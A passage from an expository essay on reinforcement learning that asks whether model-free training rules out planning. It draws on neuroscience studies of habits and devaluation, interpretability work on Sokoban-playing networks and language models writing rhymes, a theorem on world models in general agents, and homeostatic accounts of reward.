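where $s'$ is simply the state that came next on this occasion, and $P$ does not appear. Say that a jump in a video game always gains 1 point. On 70% of jumps the player lands on a platform whose best move is worth 3, and on the rest the player falls into a pit where there is nothing left to earn. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, an agent with a model values the jump at 1 + 0.9 × (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 0) = 2.89. A Q-learning agent corrects its estimate towards 3.7 after each landing and towards 1 after each fall. Over many jumps these targets average 0.7 × 3.7 + 0.3 × 1, which is also 2.89. The two agents end up with the same value, but the Q-learning agent has no record of the 70%. If the pit gets wider, the agent with a model can change one probability and recalculate, while the other has to fall in repeatedly before its estimate catches up.

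Policy-gradient rules adjust the policy directly, and developers use them for most reinforcement learning on language models. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, derives the basic version from the probability of a whole episode $\tau$, a sequence of states and actions:

$$p_\theta(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{\text{steps}}\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a)$$

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. Training can change the policy's probabilities, $\pi_\theta$, but not the environment's, $P$. If an agent turns left with probability 0.5, and a left turn leads to food with probability 0.7, the chance of a left turn that leads to food is 0.35. Training can raise the 0.5, but no change to the weights will alter the 0.7. So when we ask which change to the weights would increase the expected reward $J$, every term for the environment drops out:

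$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau)\sum_{\text{steps}}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

The agent plays an episode, and the rule then makes each of its moves more probable in proportion to the episode's total reward, $R(\tau)$. Practical versions first compare the reward with a baseline. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, describe two that are common for language models. Proximal policy optimization gets its baseline from a critic. Group relative policy optimization has no critic. It scores several answers to the same prompt, subtracts the average from each score and divides the result by the standard deviation. If three of eight answers are correct and each correct answer scores 1, the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.48. The rule then gives every token in a correct answer a weight of 1.29 and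 every token in a wrong one a weight of −0.77.

The transition terms drop out of the policy-gradient formula because the agent's weights don't affect how the world works. Their absence doesn't show what the agent has learned about the world. In the formula, $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ stands for whatever computation leads from the situation to the action, so the same formula would train a lookup table with one entry per situation or a network that predicts the result of each move before picking one.

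### Choosing without a model

Cached-value control concerns the moment of choice. Collins and Cockburn illustrate it with a student who knows that the cafeteria east of the lab serves lunches worth 1 and that the coffee shop to the west serves no food. One day the student walks east and finds a stand outside the cafeteria offering samples from the coffee shop's new menu, worth 10. A student with a model goes west the next day. A student who relies on cached values goes east again, because that has just brought a large reward. If each experience moves the estimate a tenth of the way toward the reward received, the value of going east has risen from 1 to 1.9, while the value of going west is still 0.

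Two simple algorithms that Jensen describes show that an agent can use a model for learning or for choosing without using one for both. The first learns the values of places rather than actions, using a rule that contains no transition model. To choose, it uses a model to look one step ahead and picks the action that leads to the best place. The second, Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1991, learns a model of the world and uses it to generate imaginary experience, from which it trains its stored values. It acts by looking up those values, so its control can fairly be described as cached-value even though its training used a model.

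Policy-gradient agents fit the neuroscientists' description badly for another reason, which is that they can act without any stored values. Some neuroscientists doubt that the brain stores the values of actions, and have recommended policy-gradient algorithms as a way to explain behavior without them. Fox and Loewenstein (2025), in *Is there Value in Reinforcement Learning?*, reply that these algorithms are not value-free, because they need values to learn. A more general form of the policy-gradient formula makes this explicit:

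$$\nabla_\theta J=\mathbb{E}\left[Q^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the action's value, which counts later rewards as well as the immediate one. The simplest policy-gradient algorithm, REINFORCE, estimates this value by adding up the rewards that followed the action. Immediate reward alone would not be enough. Suppose an agent can take a coin worth 0.2, which ends the game, or a key worth nothing, which opens a chest worth 1 on the next move. A rule based only on immediate reward would strengthen taking the coin and never the key. Fox and Loewenstein note one exception, the multi-armed bandit, a slot-machine problem in which choices don't affect later rewards, so an action's expected reward is the same as its value. They suggest that because psychologists use bandit problems so often, people may have come to think immediate reward drives policy-gradient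 learning in general.

Fox and Loewenstein call the values in policy-gradient learning "volatile" because the algorithm works them out from an episode, uses them to adjust the policy and then discards them. Q-learning keeps its values and derives a policy from them whenever it has to act. Fox and Loewenstein conclude that an agent is the whole algorithm, including the parts that update the network, and not just the network. This makes sense for an animal, which learns as it acts. But developers usually release a language model without the parts of the algorithm that computed those values. Someone who wants to know how the released model chooses can't find out from the role of value in its training.

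### Acting on rules of thumb

Popular psychology has strongly influenced the informal sense of "model-free". *Discovery of hierarchical representations for efficient planning*, for instance, associates model-free algorithms with fast, reflexive, habitual and unconscious responses, often called System 1, and model-based algorithms with slow, conscious deliberation. Collins and Cockburn think such pairings are tempting but unproven. Model-free algorithms have nothing to do with emotion, for example, and nobody has established that they correspond to choices people can't explain.

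A heuristic policy doesn't have to store values either. A gambler who stays with a slot machine after a win and switches after a loss follows a rule that requires remembering only the last pull. Collins and Cockburn warn that experimenters can easily mistake this behavior for cached-value control if their analysis allows for only two kinds of decision-maker. A programmer could also write a heuristic policy by hand, without any training.

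The table below applies the three meanings to five systems. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, searches ahead. It trains by playing against itself, and its network learns to predict the winner and to give higher probability to the moves that the search ranked highest.

| System | Model-free training? | Cached-value control? | Heuristic policy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overtrained rat | Unknown, though many dopamine recordings fit such a rule | Yes, if Daw and colleagues are right about habits | Apparently, since it keeps pressing for a worthless pellet |
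| Deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) | Yes | In form, since it picks the move with the highest estimated value | Depends on how the network arrives at its estimates |
| AlphaZero | No | No, though it uses learned values to judge the positions its search reaches | No |
| Recurrent network trained by policy gradient | Yes | No, since it outputs probabilities of actions rather than values | Depends on what the network learned |
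| Language model post-trained by reward | Yes in post-training, but pretraining isn't reinforcement learning | No, since it outputs probabilities of tokens, and any critic is used only in training | Depends on what the network learned |

There is a strong case for cached-value control only in the rat and the deep Q-network, and we know the learning rule only for the deep Q-network. AlphaZero trained with an explicit search, but its network could still choose moves if someone turned the search off.

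### The faulty inference

People who argue from model-free training to a lack of planning often rely on all three meanings at once:

1. Developers trained the system with a model-free learning rule.
2. The system therefore chooses by cached values.
3. Its policy is therefore heuristic, and doesn't search over outcomes.

The same chain appears in a milder form in the scientific literature. *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?* calls a strategy model-free because it doesn't represent the environment's causal structure, and says that such learning produces fast but inflexible habits. Jensen describes model-free algorithms as learning a "stimulus-response function" and relying on cached values to choose. These statements are reasonable for the algorithms that neuroscientists usually fit to behavior, which store their estimates as numbers in a table. If the learning rule has no model and the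 agent only looks up a number, no part of the agent can work out consequences.

With a neural network, step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. The learning rule determines how the weights change, but the trained network may perform a long computation between receiving its input and producing an action. Policy-gradient training doesn't even give the network stored action values to use. Step 2 still doesn't follow if "cached" covers stored preferences as well as stored values. It would then mean only that the system retrieves an action without working out where it leads, but that is still a claim about the network's computation, and model-free training doesn't guarantee it.

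Step 2 looks safer for a deep Q-network, which does output values, but calling those values cached assumes that the network retrieves them. The network has no stored entry for a screen it has never seen, so it must compute an estimate, and the Q-learning rule doesn't prevent that computation from including a forecast of what comes next. The step from 2 to 3 is sound if "heuristic" means only "without search", because cached-value control by definition excludes working out consequences, but it is less sound if the word also means crude or short-sighted, since a cached value can reflect rewards many moves away.

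The argument would work if we added the premise that this particular network doesn't compute the consequences of its actions when it chooses. Sometimes we can establish this from the design. A lookup table only retrieves stored values, and a tiny network without input or memory lacks the means to compute consequences. In other cases we would have to argue that the network is too small, that its tasks never varied enough to make forecasting worthwhile, or that a direct examination of its workings found no forecasts. These are claims about one network and its training, so the premise can be true of one agent and false of another that learned by the same rule. It has already failed for some agents, since *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019) and *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) report behavioral and internal signs of planning after model-free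 training.

Behavior alone doesn't always show whether the premise holds. An agent can store, for each situation, how often it expects to visit every other situation afterwards, which researchers call a successor representation. If a rat has stored the prediction that pressing leads to one pellet, it can multiply that by what a pellet is now worth. When pellets become disgusting, the product falls from 1 to 0 and the rat stops pressing, without searching through anything. Jensen simulated such an agent in a small grid world and moved the goal after 40 episodes. This agent and one that planned with a full model adapted quickly, but an agent with ordinary stored values did not. But in another of Jensen's simulations, a large reward appeared in a place the successor-representation agent's old policy rarely reached, and the agent kept going the wrong way because its stored predictions gave that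 place almost no weight.

A planner can also be mistaken for a model-free agent. It has to identify its goal, find a path to it in its model and then carry out the plan. Collins and Cockburn point out that if it uses the wrong model, or fails to register that the goal has changed, it will keep working for a worthless outcome, as an agent without a model would. They also note that the technical term "model" covers only how actions lead to states and how states lead to rewards. An agent that knows how quickly its environment changes, and adjusts how fast it learns to match, may still count as model-free.

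### What a model means for a language model

For a language model that only writes text, a transition model would be almost trivial, since each step just adds the chosen token to the text. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) sets this out formally, and Shen and colleagues call it "deterministic string concatenation". The value of an action therefore needs no average over possible next states. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows, the general equation reduces to

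$$Q(s_t,a_t)=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})$$

where $V(s_{t+1})$ is the value of the text once the token is in place. A poet who plans a sonnet isn't in any doubt about what happens when they write a word. The hard part is foreseeing which later lines that word will allow, and whether they will be any good. If a language model plans its text, it has to anticipate its own later choices in the same way, and a model of transitions would be no help with that.

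We can simplify further by treating a whole response as one action. *One Framework to Rule Them All* (2025) argues that training on human preferences is then a kind of bandit problem, because nothing follows the response except its score. Fox and Loewenstein set apart this case, in which expected reward and value coincide. Calling such training "model-free" conveys very little, since there is hardly any environment to model.

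A language model that uses tools does face an environment. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) contrasts single-response training, where the transition is fixed, with the training of agents, whose actions change an environment they may only partly observe. *RLFactory* (2025), a framework for training models to use tools, calls the results tools return "observation tokens". When an agent edits a program and runs its tests, the next state contains the test results, which depend on the program and perhaps on files the agent has never opened. An agent that could predict those results would have a model in the ordinary sense, and could use it to reject a bad edit before making it.

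The learning rule is still model-free when the agent uses tools, because the environment's probabilities drop out of the policy-gradient formula. But the agent may have acquired a model during pretraining. The pretraining text includes records of commands followed by their output, and next-token training on these records teaches the network to predict the output from the command. This gives the network a transition model for a small part of the world before any reward is involved, so "trained model-free" describes only the last stage of such an agent's training. Having this model does not guarantee that the agent uses it to choose actions. Collins and Cockburn observe that people can learn how a task works without using that knowledge to plan.

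### Whether model-free learning predicts habits in people

Even an agent that chose by cached values might not have habits in the psychologists' sense. In *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control*, Melnikoff, Bargh and Wood (2021) contrast two accounts. In the classic account, a situation triggers a response directly, and in some versions value plays no part. In the model-free account, the situation calls up the action's cached value. Both accounts predict that behavior will persist when its outcome loses value. However, studies of classic habits tend to keep rewards stable, while studies of model-free learning mostly use the two-step task, in which the best response keeps changing.

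*Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) combined the two-step task with outcome devaluation. In the first experiment, 90 people recruited online played two versions of the task at once, one for gold coins and one for silver. Each coin was worth 25 cents and each choice cost 1 cent. After 200 trials, the experimenters announced that the container for one kind of coin was full, so collecting more of that kind would earn nothing. Participants then made up to ten more choices in each game without seeing the results. The experimenters subtracted the number of choices in the worthless game from the number in the other game, so 10 meant a complete adjustment and 0 meant none. Most people scored near 0 or 10.

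The experimenters also scored each person on two indices, using the earlier trials. The model-free index measured how strongly a reward made people repeat a choice, and the model-based index measured how much that effect depended on whether the transition had been common or rare. People adjusted by 3.42 choices on average, and those one standard deviation higher on the model-based index adjusted by 1.26 more (standard error 0.43, p = 0.004). The corresponding difference for the model-free index was 0.18 (standard error 0.43, p = 0.669). If relying on cached values produced habits, that difference should have been clearly negative.

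The first experiment had a weakness. The color of the screen's border showed which coins were on offer, so people could stop responding to the worthless game without using anything they had learned about particular choices. In a second experiment, 95 new participants played a single game in which one destination paid gold and the other silver. For the last 50 trials before devaluation, the destination with the coin about to become worthless paid out 90% of the time and the other destination 10%. People came to prefer the choice that usually led to the destination that paid more often, and the experiment tested whether they would abandon that choice after devaluation. The model-based index again predicted who did (p = 0.0002), and the model-free index again did not (p = 0.70). Differences in how well people understood the instructions, or in how much they still wanted the worthless coins,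 did not explain the result in either experiment.

Gillan and colleagues are cautious about interpreting the lack of a relationship between model-free learning and habits. The two might be unrelated, or habits might be a default that people override when they have learned in a model-based way. The model-free and model-based indices might also reflect a single scale that the model-based one measures better, or model-free learning might matter only after much longer training. In the first experiment, a rough 95% interval for the model-free estimate runs from −0.7 to 1.0, so the data are also compatible with a modest effect, in which model-free learning promotes habits about half as strongly as model-based learning protects against them.

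Two hundred trials in one sitting also falls far short of overtraining, and some of the people who failed to adjust may have been planning, but badly. But the study measured both cached-value learning and resistance to devaluation in the same people on the same task, and found that cached-value learning didn't predict resistance to devaluation. Someone who has shown that an AI system chooses by cached values would therefore still need a devaluation test to show that it has habits.

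## Whether networks trained without a model can plan

Goal-directed control requires a model of an action's consequences and a current value for each outcome. The agent must be able to change these values without further practice of the action. An agent could have a good model of consequences but no way to change how much it values the outcomes. Researchers studying whether model-free training can produce planning have mostly looked for the model of consequences.

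### A recurrent network on the two-step task

Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2018), in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*, used a model-free learning rule with a critic to train a recurrent network with 48 memory units on a version of the two-step task. Choosing left or right each led to a different second-stage state 80% of the time. One state gave a reward on 90% of visits and the other on 10%, and these probabilities had a 2.5% chance of swapping on each trial. After 10,000 episodes of 100 trials each, the experimenters froze the weights and tested the network on 300 more episodes.

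The network behaved like a player with a model, tending to switch to the other first-stage action when a rare transition led to a reward. Eight networks with different random starting weights all gave this result. In the one network that Wang and colleagues analyzed further, the critic's errors in predicting reward also closely matched those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to what was distinctive about a model-free algorithm's errors (r² below 0.000001).

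Since the weights were frozen, the learning must have happened in the network's activity. We can write the network as two fixed functions:

$$m_t=f_W(m_{t-1},x_t,a_{t-1},r_{t-1}),\qquad \pi_t=g_W(m_t)$$

Here $m_t$ is the network's activity at step $t$, $x_t$ is what it observes, $a_{t-1}$ and $r_{t-1}$ are its last action and reward, and $\pi_t$ gives the probabilities of its next action. Training changes the weights $W$. During the test only $m$ changes, and a single trial might go like this:

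1. The network chooses left, makes a rare transition to the right-hand state and earns a reward of 1.
2. That 1 arrives as an input on the next step, while the activity still carries a trace of the state the network was in.
3. The fixed weights turn this combination into a shift in activity, towards a pattern that occurs when the right-hand state is paying.
4. The memory units copy their contents forward unless a gate clears them, so the shift lasts into the next trial.
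5. The output weights turn the new pattern into a higher probability of choosing right.

The learning rule never specified any of these steps, but they depend on the network receiving its reward as an input. When *Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) removed that input in an earlier version of the experiment, performance fell to chance. On a slot-machine task, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate for the weights at 0.00005, but the trained network's choices implied learning rates orders of magnitude higher. These implied rates rose further when the payoffs became less stable.

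It is less clear that the network looked ahead. If an ideal player starts with no idea which state is more likely to give a reward, and then gets one in the right-hand state, the probability that this state is the better one is 0.9, or 0.88 after allowing for a swap. A planner would combine this with the transition probabilities and find that choosing right has a 68% chance of reward and choosing left a 32% chance. But the transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the network could have learned to choose right whenever the right-hand state seemed better. To do this, it would have to infer which state was better, but it would not have to predict where its choices led.

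Ji-An and Mattar (2022), in *What do meta-reinforcement learning networks learn in two-stage decision-making?*, found evidence for this simpler strategy. They trained recurrent networks on a two-stage task and fitted several kinds of algorithm to the networks' choices. Planning algorithms and algorithms that only infer the task's hidden state both fitted well overall, but only the hidden-state algorithms correctly predicted how the probability of each choice changed from trial to trial. Longer training brought the networks closer to the hidden-state algorithms. The two-step result therefore shows that model-free training can produce a policy that doesn't rely on slowly adjusted cached values, but is weak evidence of planning.

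### Plans inside a Sokoban player

The puzzle game Sokoban is a harder test. The player must push boxes onto targets and can't pull them, so a box in a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level impossible. In *An investigation of model-free planning*, Guez and colleagues at DeepMind trained a recurrent network on levels with four boxes. It received a reward of 10 for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target, and lost 0.01 per move. Its memory had the same grid layout as the board, and it ran three rounds of computation before each move.

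After a billion steps of training, the recurrent network solved 99% of levels it had never seen, while an agent with a built-in procedure for simulating future moves solved 84%. This is weak evidence of planning, because an ordinary image-processing network with no memory solved 92%. Better evidence came from forcing the recurrent network to stand still for up to ten steps at the start of a level. The wait gave it no new information about the level, but it then solved about 5% more of the medium-difficulty levels. A policy that only retrieved a stored response to each board would not benefit from waiting.

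Guez and colleagues defined planning by its effects on behavior, which left open whether the network contained anything like a plan. Bush and colleagues looked for one in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. To count as planning, an agent had to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and act on them. They trained the same type of network for 250 million steps and then used linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained to predict a particular fact from a network's activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the player would next enter it, and another predicted the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either probe could also predict "never".

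Each probe received only the 32 numbers that made up a layer's activity at that square. The probes were nevertheless far more accurate than similar ones given the board itself, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict its own future moves. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets. The paths grew over successive rounds of computation, both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some levels the network first formed an obvious but blocked route, then replaced it with a longer one. Bush and colleagues take this as a sign that the network evaluates its plans, but their evidence for this consists of selected examples.

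The evidence that the network acts on its plans is much stronger, because the researchers edited the plans and observed how the network's behavior changed. They designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally took the short one. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to the network's activity at squares on the short route, and a pattern for the first move of the long route to its activity at one other square. They counted an edit as successful if the network then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they made the same edits with random patterns of similar size.

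| What the edit changed | Layer of the network | Success with the probe's patterns | Success with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| The player's route | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| The player's route | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| The player's route | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's route | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| A box's route | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| A box's route | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Each figure averages five sets of patterns, tried on 200 levels. Edits to a box's route in the first layer worked only moderately well, but the success of the other edits is hard to explain unless the network uses these patterns to choose its moves. The patterns also appeared at about the same point in training as the network's ability to benefit from extra time.

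In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues at the research organization FAR.AI (2024) found that such a network's plan predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes paces in circles at the start of a level, which gives it more time to compute, and they showed that training encourages this. In a second FAR.AI study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out part of the mechanism. Some of the network's weights encode how each move changes a position. The network uses them to extend a path square by square, and negative values mark the obstacles. Those weights are part of a transition model, which the network learned even though its learning rule doesn't use one.

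These networks can plan only within the kind of world they trained in. Their memory has the same layout as the board, and a push in Sokoban affects only neighboring squares, so the design suits the problem unusually well. The networks are flexible within the game. Guez and colleagues' network, trained with four boxes, lost only 3.5% of its performance with seven, and the network Bush and colleagues studied could still form plans when walls appeared or disappeared during a level. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simplified Pac-Man and in a network without recurrent memory. They say nobody has yet shown whether a general-purpose agent can learn to plan in a general environment.

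### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

Language models can represent almost any subject, and most of their training involves neither reward nor a built-in planner. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A pattern of activity representing "rabbit" was already present at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. When the researchers altered this pattern, the model ended the line with a different word and changed the words leading up to it.

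*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) counts a model as planning only if its internal representation of a later word has two effects. The representation must cause the model to write that word, which the paper calls forward planning, and also to write earlier words that prepare for it, which the paper calls backward planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent "Austin", but it doesn't meet the second condition if that representation isn't what causes it to write "is" next.

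One study tested Qwen-3 models with between 0.6 billion and 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". The right next word is "an", but only because "accountant" comes after it. The two smallest models always wrote "a", while the largest got more than 80% of the "an" cases right. The largest model had features, or patterns of activity with a recognizable meaning, that stood for "accountant". Switching such features off made "an" less likely, and making them five times stronger helped the models in cases they had got wrong.

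The same models planned much less when they wrote couplets. The largest completed about 60% of them with a proper rhyme. When Hanna and Ameisen replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of the first line, the model produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, which is forward planning. But the words it wrote before the new rhyme suited that rhyme no better than the original words did. The model seems to have represented the sound it needed and selected a matching word near the end of the line. A few cases were exceptions, such as a feature for "night" that became active before the model wrote "in the night".

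Probes can mislead, as Ma and Rui (2026) found in *Where's the Plan?* when they compared three families of open models. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the rhyming word about eight tokens ahead. In ordinary text, predictions that far ahead were no better than guesses based on word frequency. Ma and Rui then replaced the activity at the line break with activity from a poem with a different rhyme. Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme 63% of the time, with a wide 95% interval of 48% to 78% because the experiment used only five pairs of prompts. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never switched, so the information the probe found there had little effect on what they wrote. These two models instead relied on the last word of the first line, which remained available to them as they wrote.

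Steering experiments in *What's the Plan?*, also from 2026, changed the rhyme or the answer that many models later gave. This shows the models' internal states influence later words, but steering could also affect a model that only refers back to an earlier rhyme word. The evidence for hidden planning in these open models is therefore patchy, and it rarely extends beyond a phrase. But none of them had more than 70 billion parameters, and signs of planning generally increased with size, so the results are weak evidence about the limits of larger models. They also don't cover plans that a model writes down before it acts.

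Hanna and Ameisen suggest why pretraining may give a model little need to plan. If the model wrongly predicts "a", the training text still supplies the correct "an", so the mistake doesn't affect its next prediction. In reinforcement learning, a model that writes "a" has to continue from "a". If they are right, model-free post-training would encourage planning more than pretraining does. *Agentic Transformers Provably Learn to Search via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves mathematically that transformers, the type of network used for language models, can learn to search through reinforcement learning. But Hanna and Ameisen did not compare the two kinds of training, so their suggestion is still a hypothesis.

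### What an agent must know to reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) asked what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned. Their agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A goal might be to reach one state and then another, or to complete either of two such sequences. The depth $n$ is the largest number of sub-goals in a sequence. The failure rate $\delta$ is relative to the best possible agent, so a $\delta$ of 0.1 means the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible one on every goal up to depth $n$.

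The theorem says that anyone who knows how such an agent acts for each goal can work out an estimate $\hat P$ of every transition probability $P$ in its environment, with an error of at most

$$\left|\hat P-P\right|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

Suppose that an action leads to some state with probability 0.7 and that $\delta$ is 0.1. If the agent can handle goals with 11 sub-goals, its estimate of that probability is off by at most 0.22. With 101 sub-goals, the error is at most 0.07. The error is also at most 0.07 for an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, provided it does so on goals with 1,001 sub-goals. The guarantee is weaker for rare events, because the error can exceed the probability itself. For a probability of 0.01, with 101 sub-goals and a $\delta$ of 0.1, the error can be as large as 0.015, so the agent may treat the event as impossible.

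The proof works by giving the agent a choice between two incompatible goals and seeing which it pursues. If someone bets well on whether a bent coin will land heads more than 50 times in 100 tosses, more than 60 times, and so on, the number at which they switch from betting yes to betting no reveals roughly how often the coin lands heads. If an agent chooses well between uncertain goals, its choices reveal its environment's probabilities in the same way.

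The argument fails for agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect one may reveal nothing about the transition probabilities. The assumption about failure rates, however, may be stricter than necessary. When Richens and colleagues tested agents in a small simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the proof no longer guaranteed accurate estimates. They could still recover the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

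The theorem also makes assumptions about the environment. It has a finite number of states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the transition probabilities never change. The agent sees the complete state and always acts the same way in the same circumstances. Few of the systems in this debate meet all these conditions:

- **The two-step network** doesn't receive a goal as input, and it learned only to earn as much reward as possible in one task.
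- **The Sokoban networks** see the whole board, but they always have the same goal, and some of their mistakes are irreversible.
- **Agents that follow instructions written in formal logic** come closest. Richens and colleagues cite several that can carry out new instructions without further training, which is the setting their theorem describes.
- **Language-model agents** accept a huge range of goals and can complete long tasks, so in fields such as programming they plausibly meet the requirement for competence. But they see only part of their environment, usually choose words partly at random, and can do things that they can't undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file.

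As its title indicates, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to cases where two of the conditions that language-model agents violate don't hold. The original theorem gives good reason to expect these agents to have a model of consequences, at least in the areas where they succeed at long tasks, but it doesn't prove that they do.

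Even where the theorem applies, it doesn't show that the agent plans. Richens and colleagues state that it proves the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses it. For example, a researcher could extract the transition probabilities from a vast table listing the best action for every situation and goal, although nothing in the table calculates consequences. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that "world model" is ambiguous and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing one. Such a table would soon become impractical, since 20 states allow about ten trillion sequences of ten sub-goals. A network that handled most of them would almost certainly have to compute its answers, but that conclusion depends on the network's size as well as on the theorem.

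### Knowing what follows and knowing what it is worth

Models in machine learning often combine consequences and rewards in a single function, as Jensen's does, but outcome devaluation requires an agent to keep them separate. There is much less evidence that trained networks can revise the value of an outcome than that they can predict the outcome.

The two-step network did revise the values of states. After a reward in the right-hand state, it changed its first choice to make reaching that state more likely. But similar changes in payoff had occurred throughout training, and the network learned about each one from the rewards it received. The value of reward itself never changed. If the experimenters had decided after training that rewards were now bad, the frozen network would have kept seeking them, because its weights make it favor returning to a state where its reward input was 1.

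The Sokoban networks have a similar limitation. They can plan a new route if someone moves a target, but their input cannot represent a change in a target's value. If one of the four targets became worthless, or if putting a box on it lost points, a network would presumably still plan an effective route for pushing a box there. Bush and colleagues showed that the network's plans control its moves by editing its planned routes, but they did not edit the goal those routes served.

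Agents of the kind that Richens and colleagues describe change their behavior when their goal changes, because the goal is one of their inputs. The Sokoban networks lack this ability. However, someone else has to give the agents the new goal, whereas Adams and Dickinson's rats stopped wanting pellets without being told to. A comparable agent would discover on its own that an outcome had lost its value and then stop working for it, without first trying the action again.

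Language models could in principle do this, since they can learn from text both what an action leads to and what the result is worth. For example, an agent that writes a weekly report might read in an unrelated message that the report's only reader has left the company. To behave like the rats, it would have to connect the message with its task and stop, or at least ask whether to continue. The rhyme experiments don't test this ability, because the models' reason for finding a rhyme stayed the same throughout.

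## What takes the place of reward: innate circuitry and trained objectives

Adams and Dickinson's rats had their own source of value, so nobody had to give them a new goal. Largely inherited circuits produce a rat's hunger, nausea and pleasure, depending on the state of its body. A trained AI system has no obvious counterpart to these circuits. The score used to train it came from outside, and its developers usually release it without the software that computed that score.

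### How the body sets the worth of food

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give a formal account of where an animal's reward comes from. They describe the body as a set of quantities $h_i$, such as blood sugar and temperature, each with an ideal level $h_i^*$ called a setpoint. The drive measures how far the body is from its setpoints:

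$$D(H)=\left(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_i|^{n}\right)^{1/m}$$

The constants $n$ and $m$ determine how steeply the drive grows with distance. If an outcome changes the body's state from $H$ to $H+K$, its reward is the resulting fall in the drive:

$$r(H,K)=D(H)-D(H+K)$$

If energy is the only quantity, $n$ is 4 and $m$ is 2, then the drive is the square of the distance from the setpoint. In this example, a pellet supplies 2 units of energy.

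| Energy shortfall before eating | Drive before | Drive after | Reward from the pellet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (very hungry) | 36 | 16 | 20 |
| 2 (slightly hungry) | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 (nearly full) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 (full) | 0 | 4 | −4 |

The pellet and the formula are the same in every row, and only the state of the rat's body differs. The reward also depends on the rat's other needs. If the very hungry rat is also 6 units short of water, the pellet's reward drops from 20 to about 11.5, which fits the observation that a strong need makes animals less interested in satisfying others.

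Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that collects as much of this reward as it can, with later rewards counting for less, also keeps its body as close as possible to the setpoints. We can see why by adding up the rewards step by step, writing $D_t$ for the drive at time $t$:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}D_t$$

The animal can't change its starting drive $D_0$, so it can raise its total reward only by lowering its later drives. If later rewards counted as much as earlier ones, each fall in the drive would cancel an earlier rise, and an animal could go hungry for a week without reducing its total reward, as long as it ate at the end.

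The brain can't wait for digestion before it computes a reward, so Keramati and Gutkin suggest that taste and smell supply an estimate of $K$. In an experiment they cite, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that delivered water to the mouth but not one that delivered the same water straight to the stomach. Saccharin, conversely, tastes nourishing but supplies no energy. Even in animals, then, reward is a fallible proxy for what the body needs.

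There is some direct evidence that bodily needs affect the brain's learning signals. The hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, senses hormones that reflect hunger and stored energy. Leptin and insulin, which signal that energy is plentiful, reduce the activity of dopamine neurons, while ghrelin, which signals hunger, increases it. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) applies the theory to dopamine responses to salt, which depend on whether the animal lacks sodium. The exact shape of the drive function is much less certain, and Keramati and Gutkin support it mainly with simulations of known results.

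Both common ways of devaluing food fit the formula. Feeding a rat until it is full changes $H$, while making pellets sickening changes the rat's estimate of $K$, the effect a pellet will have on its body. Either way, the pellet's worth changes without the experimenter having to alter the rat's reward circuitry, which stays roughly fixed.

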